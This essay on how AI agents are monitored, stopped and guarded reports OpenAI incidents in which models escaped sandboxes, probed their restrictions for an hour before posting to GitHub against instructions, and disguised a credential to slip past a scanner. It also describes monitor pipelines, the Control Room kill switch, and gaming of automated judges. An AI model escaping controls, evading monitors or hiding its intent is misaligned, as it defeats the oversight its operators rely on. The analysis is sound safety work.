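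In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for this process in its own research. By then it had a more serious reason to do so. In July, several of its models had got around their controls during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring scheme that works as follows:

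1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. These examine the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces something concerning.
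4. If the agent has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step makes a pause the default in cases of doubt, which is similar to failing closed but depends on people to carry it out. OpenAI says the teams "are expected to pause" the run if they can't clear the flag in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the run "stops", which makes the step sound automatic. If both periods run to their limits, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble, plus the time it takes to pause it.

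The scheme covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that was then unreleased, it covers all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web adds that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing power it monitors.

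Having the most thorough investigator examine everything would cost far more than having it examine only what a detector passes on. Suppose the detector adds 1 percent to the cost of running an agent, and a full review of the agent's work costs as much as the work itself. Reviewing everything would double the bill. Reviewing only the 10 percent of the work that the detector passes on would add 1 + 0.10 × 100, or 11 percent.

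The saving comes with more misses, because the later stages never examine what the detector lets through. In a hypothetical example, if the detector catches 90 percent of unsafe activity and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the unsafe activity it receives, together they catch 81 percent. Anthropic's two-stage guard also missed more than its first stage alone, though it raised far fewer false alarms.

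By October the scheme had a clearer structure. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers: detectors of internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. Humans respond after these layers. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

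Some of this depends on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be a reliable record. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives. In the July case, the model openly described what it was doing, which made the monitor's task much easier than if it had concealed its purpose.

### An alert in 12 minutes and a stop after two and a half hours

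On 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet, although it was supposed to be working in a sandbox. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timing from the company's incident report:

- An alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact with an outside service.
- A member of staff acknowledged it about three minutes later.
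- The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't.
- Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The episode lasted roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes, and detection and acknowledgement took less than a tenth of that. The monitor raised an alert after 12 minutes, comfortably within the August standard's 30-minute target. An instant alert would have shortened the episode by only those 12 minutes if everything else had stayed the same.

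If this was a highest-priority alert, the August scheme required staff to pause the run unless they could clear the alarm within 30 minutes. The run continued for about two and a half hours. Staff may have been investigating, or they may have assumed for a while that the automatic stop had worked, but the timings don't show which. If they did assume that, having the automatic stop was worse than having none, because without it somebody would probably have stopped the run by hand much sooner.

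OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, and it said it would not resume training the model involved.

### How Control Room carries out a stop order

Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced a central system for tracking model workloads across its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

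A language model can act only if some computer runs it to produce the next piece of text. Engineers call this inference, and each new step requires another request for it. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, explains how Control Room uses this fact:

1. The monitoring system finds a problem. Depending on the risk, it either issues an alert or moves directly to pausing the job.
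2. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
3. When the job next requests inference, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. It finds that the job doesn't, and refuses. The agent can't produce another word or another tool call.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache in the permission check, which stores recent answers so that the software needn't look them up for every request. If the cache has just stored permission for a job to run, the job can continue briefly after Control Room withdraws that permission. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay and aims for an immediate stop. The trade-off is probably that a shorter-lived cache requires more lookups and leaves jobs more exposed to a brief fault in Control Room.

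Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all inference requests that depend on it until the service returns. An agent therefore gains nothing by disabling it. This is an advantage over a system that has to send a stop signal to every machine, because such a signal can get lost, whereas a job under Control Room stops if it doesn't receive permission to continue.

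A fault in one central system could halt the company's research. That seems acceptable for training runs, because an interrupted run wastes time and computing power but can usually resume. A similar halt would be harder to accept in a service that a hospital relied on.

Control Room covers OpenAI's research workloads but not its customer products. According to 凤凰网科技, it now covers all research tasks with the company's most advanced models, and OpenAI is extending it to others. Customer services run on a more centralised architecture, which has its own means of withdrawing a model and handling emergencies. So if the purchasing agent ran on an OpenAI model, the firm couldn't count on Control Room to stop it and would need its own switch, such as a setting that makes its software refuse every tool call from the agent.

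If Control Room had been working in September and staff had ordered a stop as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have lost access to the model within about 16 minutes of its first outside contact. An automatic order at the moment of the alert would have cut this to under 13 minutes. Both figures assume an immediate decision to stop the agent, and no switch can make that decision. Even 35 seconds is too slow to prevent some kinds of damage, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds.

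Halting the model's output may not stop a program that the agent has already started, such as one that copies files to another computer. To stop the copying, someone has to end the program, cut the network connection or cancel the credentials it uses.

### How much to switch off

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single-button kill switch for AI. Powerful systems run across many computers, so companies are building layers of defence to detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. According to Stan, the developer may not control all the data centres that run a large model, and these are built to avoid single points of failure. This redundancy keeps a service running through a power cut, but it also makes the service harder to turn off on purpose.

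*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups the options by the level at which someone intervenes, from chips and physical infrastructure to the software and communications through which an AI system acts. Each level offers both narrow and broad actions. For example, a network operator could block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or shut down entirely.

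Broader actions reach more of the problem but cause more collateral damage. For the purchasing agent, the firm might choose among these:

| Action | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the payment tool | The firm | The agent's legitimate payments |
| Refuse all of the agent's tool calls | The firm | Its searches and messages too |
| Cancel the firm's access to the model | The firm or the model's provider | Every other agent the firm runs on that model |
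| Withdraw the model from service | The model's provider | The work of all its other customers |
| Cut power to the data centre | The data centre's operator | Services that have nothing to do with AI agents |

The first row is enough for a false invoice. A wider shutdown makes sense when nobody knows where the agent is running or what it can reach. Ji and colleagues contrast a criminal who misuses a commercial model with an agent that has left its contained environment without its operator's knowledge. A provider could stop the criminal by blocking an address or an account, but stopping the agent may require organisations to coordinate several broad actions at once.

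Much of the delay may therefore come from finding the right person. Ji and colleagues suggest that anyone who orders a shutdown needs to know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. Verification matters because an automatic stop can fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did in the September incident.

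Control Room is unusual because it normally stops one job by its number, but its own failure stops every job that depends on it. A shutdown at any level also depends on the system not trying to avoid it. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

US politicians have proposed to make such switches compulsory, and they disagree about who should hold them. Stan describes three efforts as they stood in late September 2026:

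- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system.
- Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.
- An executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed on 18 September tells state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

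An order from a government department adds another decision to the chain, so it is unlikely to be faster than a company that is willing to act. Its main value would be in cases where the company is unwilling. The regular checks in California's order address a more ordinary problem, which is that nobody finds out whether a rarely used switch works until they need it.

### What can people undo?

A shutdown prevents further actions but doesn't reverse earlier ones. Once the purchasing agent has stopped, staff can restore the supplier's old bank details from a backup, cancel orders that haven't shipped, and replace the agent's passwords. Whether they can recover the payment depends on the bank and how quickly staff call it.

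Another of OpenAI's July examples shows the limit of this kind of repair. OpenAI had its long-running model work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest asks for submissions on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way past the restrictions on outside access, found one, and posted the result on GitHub.

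OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already read it and used the method, and six later records cite it. One entry that built on it came from another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which credited the submission. Disclosing a training trick did little damage, but a firm would be equally unable to take back a leaked customer list.

The hour would also have given a trajectory monitor that responded within minutes plenty of time to notice an agent repeatedly testing its restrictions, and the monitor could have paused the agent before anything became public. Persistence makes an agent more likely to get past a barrier, but it also gives slower controls more chances to act, which makes them useful against harm that takes many steps. They had no such chance in the PocketOS deletion, and they are nearly useless against harm that takes a single step unless someone can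 reverse it.

Removing access is quicker than restoring it. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume. Meanwhile, engineers separated workloads from each other and from the internet, and reduced software's permanent privileges. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads with Astra were still waiting to move to the more secure environments.

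### How can slow learning improve the fast checks?

An agent will probably repeat the mistake when it resumes unless someone changes its controls. The firm could add a rule that bars the agent from editing bank details. The rule might take an afternoon to write and a few days to test. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of repair. It leaves the agent's model unchanged and adjusts the safeguards around it at two speeds.

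After each task, the system revises a set of written safeguards, using the trajectory and feedback on how the task ended. The safeguards include safety instructions for the agent, a memory of past lessons, procedures for recurring dangers, permission rules, and a policy for applying a guard model's verdicts. After 512 tasks, the system also retrains the guard model, using its past verdicts and feedback on whether each action was risky.

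The retraining penalises the guard most for passing an unsafe action, but also for blocking a safe one, so the guard can't improve its score just by blocking more. Two further terms in the training formula keep each update small and hold the guard close to its original behaviour. Updates affect only later tasks, as they would in real use.

Cheng and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 1,024 simulated tasks from two safety benchmarks. The agent ran on a DeepSeek model:

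| Safeguards | Tasks with an unsafe outcome | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Guard model alone | 28.1% | 26.8% |
| SafeCoEvo's safeguards, never updated | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE, the strongest rival, updated after each task | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| SafeCoEvo, written safeguards updated after each task | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| SafeCoEvo, with the guard retrained as well | 14.0% | 76.1% |

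The paper's main result is a 10.05 percent reduction in unsafe outcomes compared with SHE. This figure is in percentage points, from 24.06 to 14.01 percent, so the proportional reduction is about 42 percent. The agent also completed more tasks as it became safer. By contrast, agents in the Verifier Tax experiments seldom recovered after a block.

The quicker updates, which revised the written safeguards, lowered the unsafe share by about 10 percentage points. Retraining the guard lowered it by another 4 points. This somewhat understates the effect of retraining, because the retrained guard was used only in the second half of the sequence, where the difference was nearly 8 points.

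The advantage of retraining was less clear on 300 further tasks, which Cheng and colleagues ran with all the safeguards frozen. With the updated written safeguards, 7.67 percent of outcomes were unsafe, and the guard retrained after 512 tasks did not change that figure. A guard retrained on all 1,024 tasks lowered it to 5.67 percent, a difference of about six tasks. In a separate test of the guard alone, retraining raised its detection of unsafe cases from 72.8 to 75.5 percent and its false-alarm rate from 10.4 to 11.7 percent. When danger is rare, the extra false alarms could easily matter more than the extra detections.

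How long this takes depends on how many tasks the agents complete each day. A firm whose agents complete 100 a day would reach 512 tasks in a little over five days. At ten a day, it would need more than seven weeks.

Feedback is also slower and less reliable in real use than in the benchmark, which reported whether the outcome was safe after each simulated task. If the purchasing agent pays a thief, the firm may find out only a month later, when the real supplier complains about an unpaid invoice. Until then the payment counts as a success, and the system could learn that such payments are safe. Something similar happens when the baroreflex resets around a pressure that is too high and begins to maintain it.

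### Retraining and new tests

Retraining can weaken a tendency that causes many kinds of failure, whereas a new rule blocks only one. OpenAI found that its models retained their instructions less well over long stretches of work. A gate could not have corrected this, because it can only refuse the resulting calls. OpenAI trained the model to retain instructions better, and reports that it then stayed within its users' wishes for longer.

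OpenAI also turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, with trajectories as long as those in real use. It reported that models that did better on these tests then behaved more safely in deployment, but published no figures. Such evaluations let a developer check later models for the same failures before anyone uses them. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, December 2026) places these fixed tests alongside two other methods: monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which investigators try to provoke bad behaviour.

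Retraining can also harm the faster controls. The Next Web cites earlier OpenAI research in which monitoring a model's reasoning failed to eliminate all misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. The danger seems greatest when developers use the monitor's alarms as a training signal. A model can then reduce the alarms either by behaving better or by writing reasoning that looks more innocent, and the monitor alone can't distinguish the two. OpenAI's October account discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

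The slowest corrections also disrupt development the most. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tested its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, with no restart date, until smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

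## Where does the comparison fail because agent actions have no set point?

Set-point control needs a measured quantity, a reference value, and an actuator that moves the quantity in a known direction. A thermostat has the room's temperature, a setting of 20°C, and heating that reliably warms the room. The purchasing agent's controls can block a payment, freeze an account or retrain a guard model, but most of the agent's actions have no quantity like temperature for those controls to correct.

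### What set-point control needs

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) defines the error in a feedback loop as the set point minus the measured output. With a set point of 100 mmHg, a pressure of 90 gives an error of +10 and a pressure of 108 gives an error of −8. The size of the error determines how strongly the controller acts, and the sign determines the direction.

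The rule that the residual error equals the disturbance ÷ (1 + G) also assumes that the correction opposes the error. If an electrician wires a heat pump backwards, so that it cools a cold room, the gain G is negative. With G at −0.5, a 10-degree disturbance produces an error of 10 ÷ 0.5, or 20 degrees.

Of the three requirements, the reference value is probably the least serious one for agents to lack. Physiologists dispute how the body's reference arises and whether it exists. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* calls set points a decades-old puzzle, and *Linking the Extended Autonomic System with the Homeostat Theory* describes comparators such as a "barostat" as metaphors. Beard and colleagues' model settled at a steady pressure without containing a target, so a real quantity and a dependable direction of correction can produce a steady level without a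 stored target. A firm can write down any target it likes, but the target is useless without a quantity to compare with it and a correction that reliably helps.

Two facts about the purchasing agent show the difference:

| | Spending per hour | Whether it paid the right supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The total of the last hour's payments | None, because the payee is either right or wrong |
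| Reference value | Whatever the manager chooses, say €150 | None, because "right" is not a value to subtract from |
| Actuator with a known direction | Holding payments back lowers spending | None, because blocking a payment stops a thief but also stops a genuine supplier |

An account number with one wrong digit may belong to a stranger or to nobody, so a small error in the number doesn't make the payment nearly correct. The software also can't use the size of an error to choose the direction of a correction, because deciding whether to block the payment means determining whether the payee is genuine, and once that is determined, no feedback loop is needed.

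Spending per hour meets all three requirements, but a set point would still be an odd way to control it, because the manager wants a limit and doesn't object to the agent spending less. In an hour with no purchases, the error would be +€150, and the controller would push the agent to buy something to reduce it.

Set points make more sense when an agent runs physical equipment, because a plant has temperatures and flows to regulate. *The CASE Framework* describes work that places language models inside industrial control systems, with overrides that hand control to a cautious fallback or a human operator when the model runs out of allowed attempts. But those set points apply to the plant, and holding a boiler at the right temperature doesn't settle whether the agent should have run a particular command.

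### Safe sets

A safe set is the collection of states a system is allowed to be in, with no preferred point among them. It may be the best substitute for a set point, and it has a precedent in the study of homeostasis. According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formalised homeostasis as keeping a system's essential variables inside a viable region.

Engineers describe a safe set with a function h that is zero or more inside the set and negative outside it. For a budget, h can simply be the money left. A control barrier function is an h for which some available action always satisfies a condition on how fast h may fall. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a paper on motion planning, gives the condition for a system that moves in steps:

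**h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now), where 0 < γ ≤ 1**

Suppose an agent has $1,000 left and γ is 0.2. At least 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 must remain after the next step, so the agent can spend at most $200 on it. If it spends the full limit each time, the limit falls to $160 and then to $128. A smaller γ keeps the agent further from the boundary. With γ at 1, the agent may spend everything at once but may not overspend, which is an ordinary spending cap.

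The guarantee comes from meeting the condition at every step. If the agent starts with a positive budget, at least (1 − γ)ᵏ of it remains after k steps, so the budget never becomes negative.

The condition limits spending per step, not per hour. Ten maximum payments, each 20 percent of what remained, would use up 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent, of the money. Software can issue ten payments within seconds, so a firm that wanted a clerk to have time to react would need to define a step as an hour or a day. The condition would also block a genuine $300 invoice while $1,000 was still available.

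The check can also miss future costs. A subscription that costs $100 now and $100 a month for the next eleven months passes today, although it commits the firm to $1,200. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this with a learned barrier, which is positive only while the remaining budget covers the predicted future cost. The barrier would discourage the subscription if the prediction was right, but it replaces a sum that an accountant could verify with a learned estimate.

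A safety filter usually enforces a barrier condition by changing a proposed command as little as possible. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes filters that adjust a model's commands in this way before they take effect. Such a filter needs a measure of distance between actions, which most tool calls don't have. It can reduce an excessive payment to the limit, but it can't correct a payment to a thief in the same way, because there is no nearest permitted payee.

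*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which applies barrier conditions to a model's text, identifies states in which the controller cannot immediately change the quantity it uses to protect the margin. In those states, whether the condition holds depends on where the system was already heading. The purchasing agent could be in a similar position if several subscriptions were about to renew and it could not cancel them in time.

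### Guardrails that look ahead

A safe set is most useful if it excludes states from which failure has become unavoidable, even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built guardrails for language-model agents on this principle. Their starting point is a failure margin, which measures the distance to an outcome that must not happen. The guardrail estimates a safety value:

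**safety value = the smallest margin the agent will ever reach if it does its best to avoid failure from now on**

If this value is negative, even the best possible behaviour leads to failure. The guardrail has a monitor, which estimates the value after a proposed action, and a fallback policy, which supplies a safer action when the estimate is too low. Otherwise the guardrail does not intervene. Pandya and colleagues trained both parts together by trial and error in simulations, using a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

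Their shopping test shows why it helps to look ahead. An agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout, so the failure margin was the budget minus the cart total. In one case the cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove only five. An unguarded Llama agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, but the third made failure unavoidable. Before it, the agent could still have finished at $31.46 by removing the three most expensive items. Afterward, the remaining items cost $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99, and removing the two most expensive would have left $50.99. The agent actually checked out at $118.98.

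The guardrail, ReGuard, met the budget for seven of eight starting carts, including this one. GPT-4o, a much larger model with no special training for the task, also met it for seven, and the unguarded Llama models met it for four or five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these systems confidently, but GPT-4o's result suggests that a capable model may not need a specially trained guardrail for simple arithmetic like this.

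The driving test was larger. A model received a written description of a car's position and the obstacles around it, and chose among three steering options at each step. Here the failure margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The results when each system steered the car throughout were:

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that knew the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
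| ReGuard, from text alone | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models in this comparison are well behind current ones, so ReGuard's lead over them may no longer hold. It is more telling that ReGuard came close to the guardrail with full information, because this shows how much a model can learn about physical danger from text. ReGuard was also overconfident, predicting only 56 percent of the cases in which an action led to a failure that its fallback policy could not prevent.

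Pandya and colleagues also tested whether stopping is a safe response. They trained a version of Llama Guard, which detects danger but offers no alternative action, and let it halt the simulation. This guard had the lowest failure rate because a halted simulation can't record a crash, whereas a real car at speed can't stop instantly. The cars reached their goal no more often than without the guard. Adding a fallback policy helped little, because the guard detected danger only one step ahead, often too late to steer away.

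Refusing a payment is usually safer than halting a car, but it could still breach a contract, so stopping is not always safe in office work either.

The actuator became weaker when it worked through a person, who may ignore even correct advice. In a further test, the researchers gave the model the correct steering choice, and the model passed it on as spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. ReGuard's interventions raised safe arrivals from 44.9 to 64.2 percent with an ordinary driver. With a driver who ignored advice that didn't sound urgent, safe arrivals rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent, and 57.1 percent of trips still failed.

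These experiments are good evidence that control theory can guide agents without a set point, but they depend on margins measured in metres and dollars. Training requires a simulator that reliably classifies outcomes as safe or unsafe, and each guardrail works for one fixed definition of safety. A simulator could flag a payment to a thief only if its designers had already decided which simulated suppliers were thieves. In real use, the firm doesn't know which of its suppliers are thieves.

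### When nobody can write down the safe set

Some boundaries have no natural unit. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that designers should still treat a model in use as a system moving through states, some of them safe. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a safe state never enters an unsafe one.

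The argument depends on the difference between detecting a violation and preventing one. A classifier that labels a reply as harmful detects a violation. To prevent harm, a mechanism has to restrict the model to admissible actions, meaning those that keep the next state safe whatever the user or the surroundings do. An action gate restricts actions in this way. If its rules were complete and its information correct, it could keep an agent within the set of safe states without a set point.

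Ramnauth and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't fully know the safe set or how actions change the state, so a guardrail works from approximations. It blocks some harmless actions if its approximate safe set lies wholly inside the true one, and allows some harmful ones if the approximation extends beyond it.

One practical response is to define acceptable behaviour by what it excludes. Ramnauth and colleagues used their framework for small talk, autism therapy at home, and calming conflicts in schools. Good small talk has no correct sentence to aim for, but its boundaries are fairly clear: it isn't a task, a lecture or an intimate confession. Language models drifted towards giving information and help even when told to chat casually. A second component, the observer, checked each reply against several such boundaries and kept the conversation steadier than a carefully written prompt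 did.

The same approach could work for payments. A firm might struggle to define a trustworthy supplier, but it can prohibit payments to accounts whose details changed within the past week or came only from an email. Such rules allow a wide range of payments, with no set point within that range for the agent to return to.

The observer can also score how far a reply lies from a boundary. For example, if replies to a frustrated user must have an empathy score of at least 0.50, a reply that scores 0.47 falls short by 0.03. The observer accepts it with a tolerance of 0.05 but rejects it with a tolerance of 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 falls short by 0.29 and fails at either tolerance. The subtraction has the same form as the one for blood pressure, but someone had to choose how to turn empathy into a number.

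### Can a score stand in for pressure?

If empathy can be scored, perhaps risk can be too. A guard could rate the risk of each step in an agent's work from 0 to 1, compare the rating with a normal value, and tighten the controls as the rating rises. The normal value would serve as a set point, and the response could be proportionate instead of all or nothing.

Perhaps the best evidence for the idea comes from activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three open models as they played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activations during full role-play from the average during normal behaviour as an assistant. This gave them a direction, and a model's position along it is a single number that shows how close the model is to its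 usual character.

Lu and colleagues use software that raises the position to a threshold if it falls below it, and otherwise leaves it alone. With a threshold of 5, a position of 3 becomes 5 and a position of 7 stays at 7. They set the threshold near the assistant's average position. In two of the models, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent when users tried to get past safety training by assigning the model a character. Scores on four tests of ability did not fall.

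This is the closest match to blood pressure in the work on agents, because it has a measured quantity, a typical value and an intervention whose direction the researchers had tested. However, a model's position correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with its later rate of harmful answers. Squaring those correlations suggests that position accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. An angel persona and a demon persona were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

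A model can also do harm while behaving as it usually does. Practical, well-defined requests kept the models close to their normal position, and paying an invoice is such a request, so the purchasing agent would probably register as normal while it paid a thief.

The normal value can also vary by language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) checked one model in 31 languages against a threshold calibrated in English. The model's ordinary behaviour fell below the threshold in all 30 other languages, so an intervention triggered by that threshold would have altered the model even when nothing was wrong.

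Other controllers take their numbers from a model's judgement. *Gubernaut* calculates a provocation score from each message that an agent receives:

**provocation = intensity × hostility**

A small model rates each message's intensity from 0 to 1 and its emotional tone from −1 to +1, and only a negative tone counts as hostility. A message with intensity 0.8 and tone −0.5 scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The controller tracks arousal, which rises with provocation and falls by a fixed amount each turn, and instructs the agent to stay calm when arousal is high. Judges rated agents with the controller as calmer in 15 of 16 combinations of agent and judge.

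That is a feedback loop, and the controller follows fixed arithmetic, but the numbers it receives are another model's estimates. The developer makes clear that these numbers measure emotion and repetition, not whether the agent's work is true or good, so a polite email with false bank details would score zero for provocation.

### The score is a judgement

A stretch receptor in an artery responds to a physical force, but a risk score is a model's interpretation of text, which may be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a field report on automated evaluation, a language model rated software from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability. Its ratings differed from expert reviewers' by 0.96 points on average. If a firm required a rating of at least 4, a program the experts would rate 3 could easily pass.

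A doctor can check a faulty blood pressure gauge against a better one, but a risk score usually has to be checked against another judgement, made by a stronger model or a person. Guard models have measurable error rates only because somebody has already labelled the test cases.

A single number also discards information. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, which *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* restates for agents, a regulator can't neutralise every disturbance if it can distinguish fewer states than the system it regulates. If a payment with a mistyped amount and a payment to a thief both score 0.7, the score doesn't show that the first needs a corrected figure and the second needs a phone call.

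Anything that depends on a score may also come to optimise against it. The same field report describes a second model that rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to the experts'. In an early prototype, this model replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the system treated the change as an improvement. The judge then produced prose with no ratings in it, even though every component had behaved as specified. The report concludes that mechanical rules should have final authority, so that a rule can overturn a model's approval but a model can't overturn a rule's rejection.

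An agent in training could find similar gaps. If the firm rewarded the purchasing agent for finishing tasks with low risk scores, and large payments scored high, the agent might learn to split one payment into five, which would lower the score without lowering the risk. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. Blood pressure regulation doesn't have this problem, since the heart isn't rewarded for causing false readings in the receptors.

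Risk scores can still be useful despite these problems. A doctor's judgement that a patient looks unwell is also imprecise, but it is a good reason to take a closer look. Reviewers can likewise use a risk score to decide which trajectories to read first. The score is much less suitable as the quantity for an automatic controller to hold steady.

### When the normal value drifts

A firm could learn a reference from the agent's past behaviour instead of choosing one. Software would record what the agent usually spends, which tools it uses and when it works, and raise an alarm when the agent departs from that pattern. The firm would not need a theory of what is safe, and the software could catch a stolen account quickly.

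It is hard to decide when to update the pattern. Suppose the agent normally spends €1,000 a week, and an alarm sounds if spending rises more than 25 percent above the previous week's. If spending grows by 20 percent a week, whether through a fault or gradual theft, it reaches about €4,300 after eight weeks with no alarm. The baseline rises with the spending, much as the baroreflex resets around a blood pressure that stays high. A fixed baseline of €1,000 with the same margin would have raised the alarm in the second week.

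A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because it doesn't adjust as a firm grows. If the business opened a second office, the alarm would sound every week until somebody changed the limit or began to ignore the alarm.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* suggests separating enforcing a limit from changing it. A fast inner loop would keep an agent's goal within an allowed region by repeating the original task, tracking current goals and replanning when the agent nears the edge. A slow outer loop would change the region only when violations persist despite the inner loop. It could rewrite the goal, divide it into smaller ones, or ask a person. Combining the two loops leads either to rigidity or to uncontrolled drift. The proposal is conceptual, but it explains the failure in the spending example, where the same weekly calculation both enforced the limit and moved it.

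For the purchasing agent, software could apply the limit and a manager could approve any increase. The firm would also benefit from one limit that is never adjusted to match recent behaviour, such as an annual budget. In the body, the balance between salt intake and excretion plays a similar role, although the blood pressure at which the two balance can change.

### Errors that don't cancel and agents that plan

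Negative feedback usually acts on an error that already exists, so it works only if the system can survive the error and reverse it. If blood pressure runs 3 mmHg low for a minute, the reflex can raise it again with little lasting harm. But if a firm's agent pays a thief, the firm can't make up for it by taking extra care over the next invoice. An action gate avoids this problem by deciding whether to allow an action before it happens, but that is different from reducing a deviation from a set point.

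Averages are also misleading for agent actions. Blood pressure that is slightly too high in the morning and slightly too low at night may be acceptable on average, but an agent that deletes a production database does not make up for it by handling 999 other requests perfectly.

The comparison also fails because an agent may plan around its controls. The formula disturbance ÷ (1 + G) holds only if the disturbance is independent of the gain. That is true when a person stands up, because gravity doesn't pull harder when the baroreflex is strong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gain of 4 would cut a disturbance of 10 units to 2, but that the stronger control led the agent to put three times the effort into getting past it. The disturbance would become 30 units and the residual error 6.

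Agents can respond to controls in this way. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential after a scanner blocked it, and a thief who writes to the purchasing agent can also try a new story after each refusal. So a guard that performs well against a fixed set of attacks may do worse against an attacker or agent that can adapt to it. Infection, where the germs evolve, is a closer parallel than the body's control of blood pressure.

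### Controls attached from outside

The baroreflex evolved with the heart and vessels it regulates, whereas a firm attaches guards to an agent after somebody else has trained the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) examines this separation and compares it with Descartes' division of mind from body. The separation is between a model that learned mainly by predicting text and the ordinary software that runs its tool calls, stores its memory, enforces permissions and decides when it must stop.

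An agent begins with prediction and its developers add control afterwards, whereas brains developed control first. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilised posture and breathing, and newer circuits adjusted these older circuits without replacing them. On this account, the brain predicts because prediction helps it control behaviour.

An agent's model and the software around it communicate through a narrow channel of text and structured tool calls. If the software has a spending limit, the model gets no information about it unless someone writes it into the prompt or the software returns a refusal. A person's brain, by contrast, continuously receives signals about the body's state, such as a racing heart. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the narrow channel makes agents sensitive to small changes in the format of prompts and tools. It can also leave a model poor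 at predicting the effects of its actions, because it learned from records of people's actions, not its own.

Guards that give the agent reasons for their decisions improve the feedback without removing the separation, and *The CASE Framework* reports that such designs outperform filters that only allow or block. But these reasons don't measure a deviation, because agent actions have no set point to deviate from.

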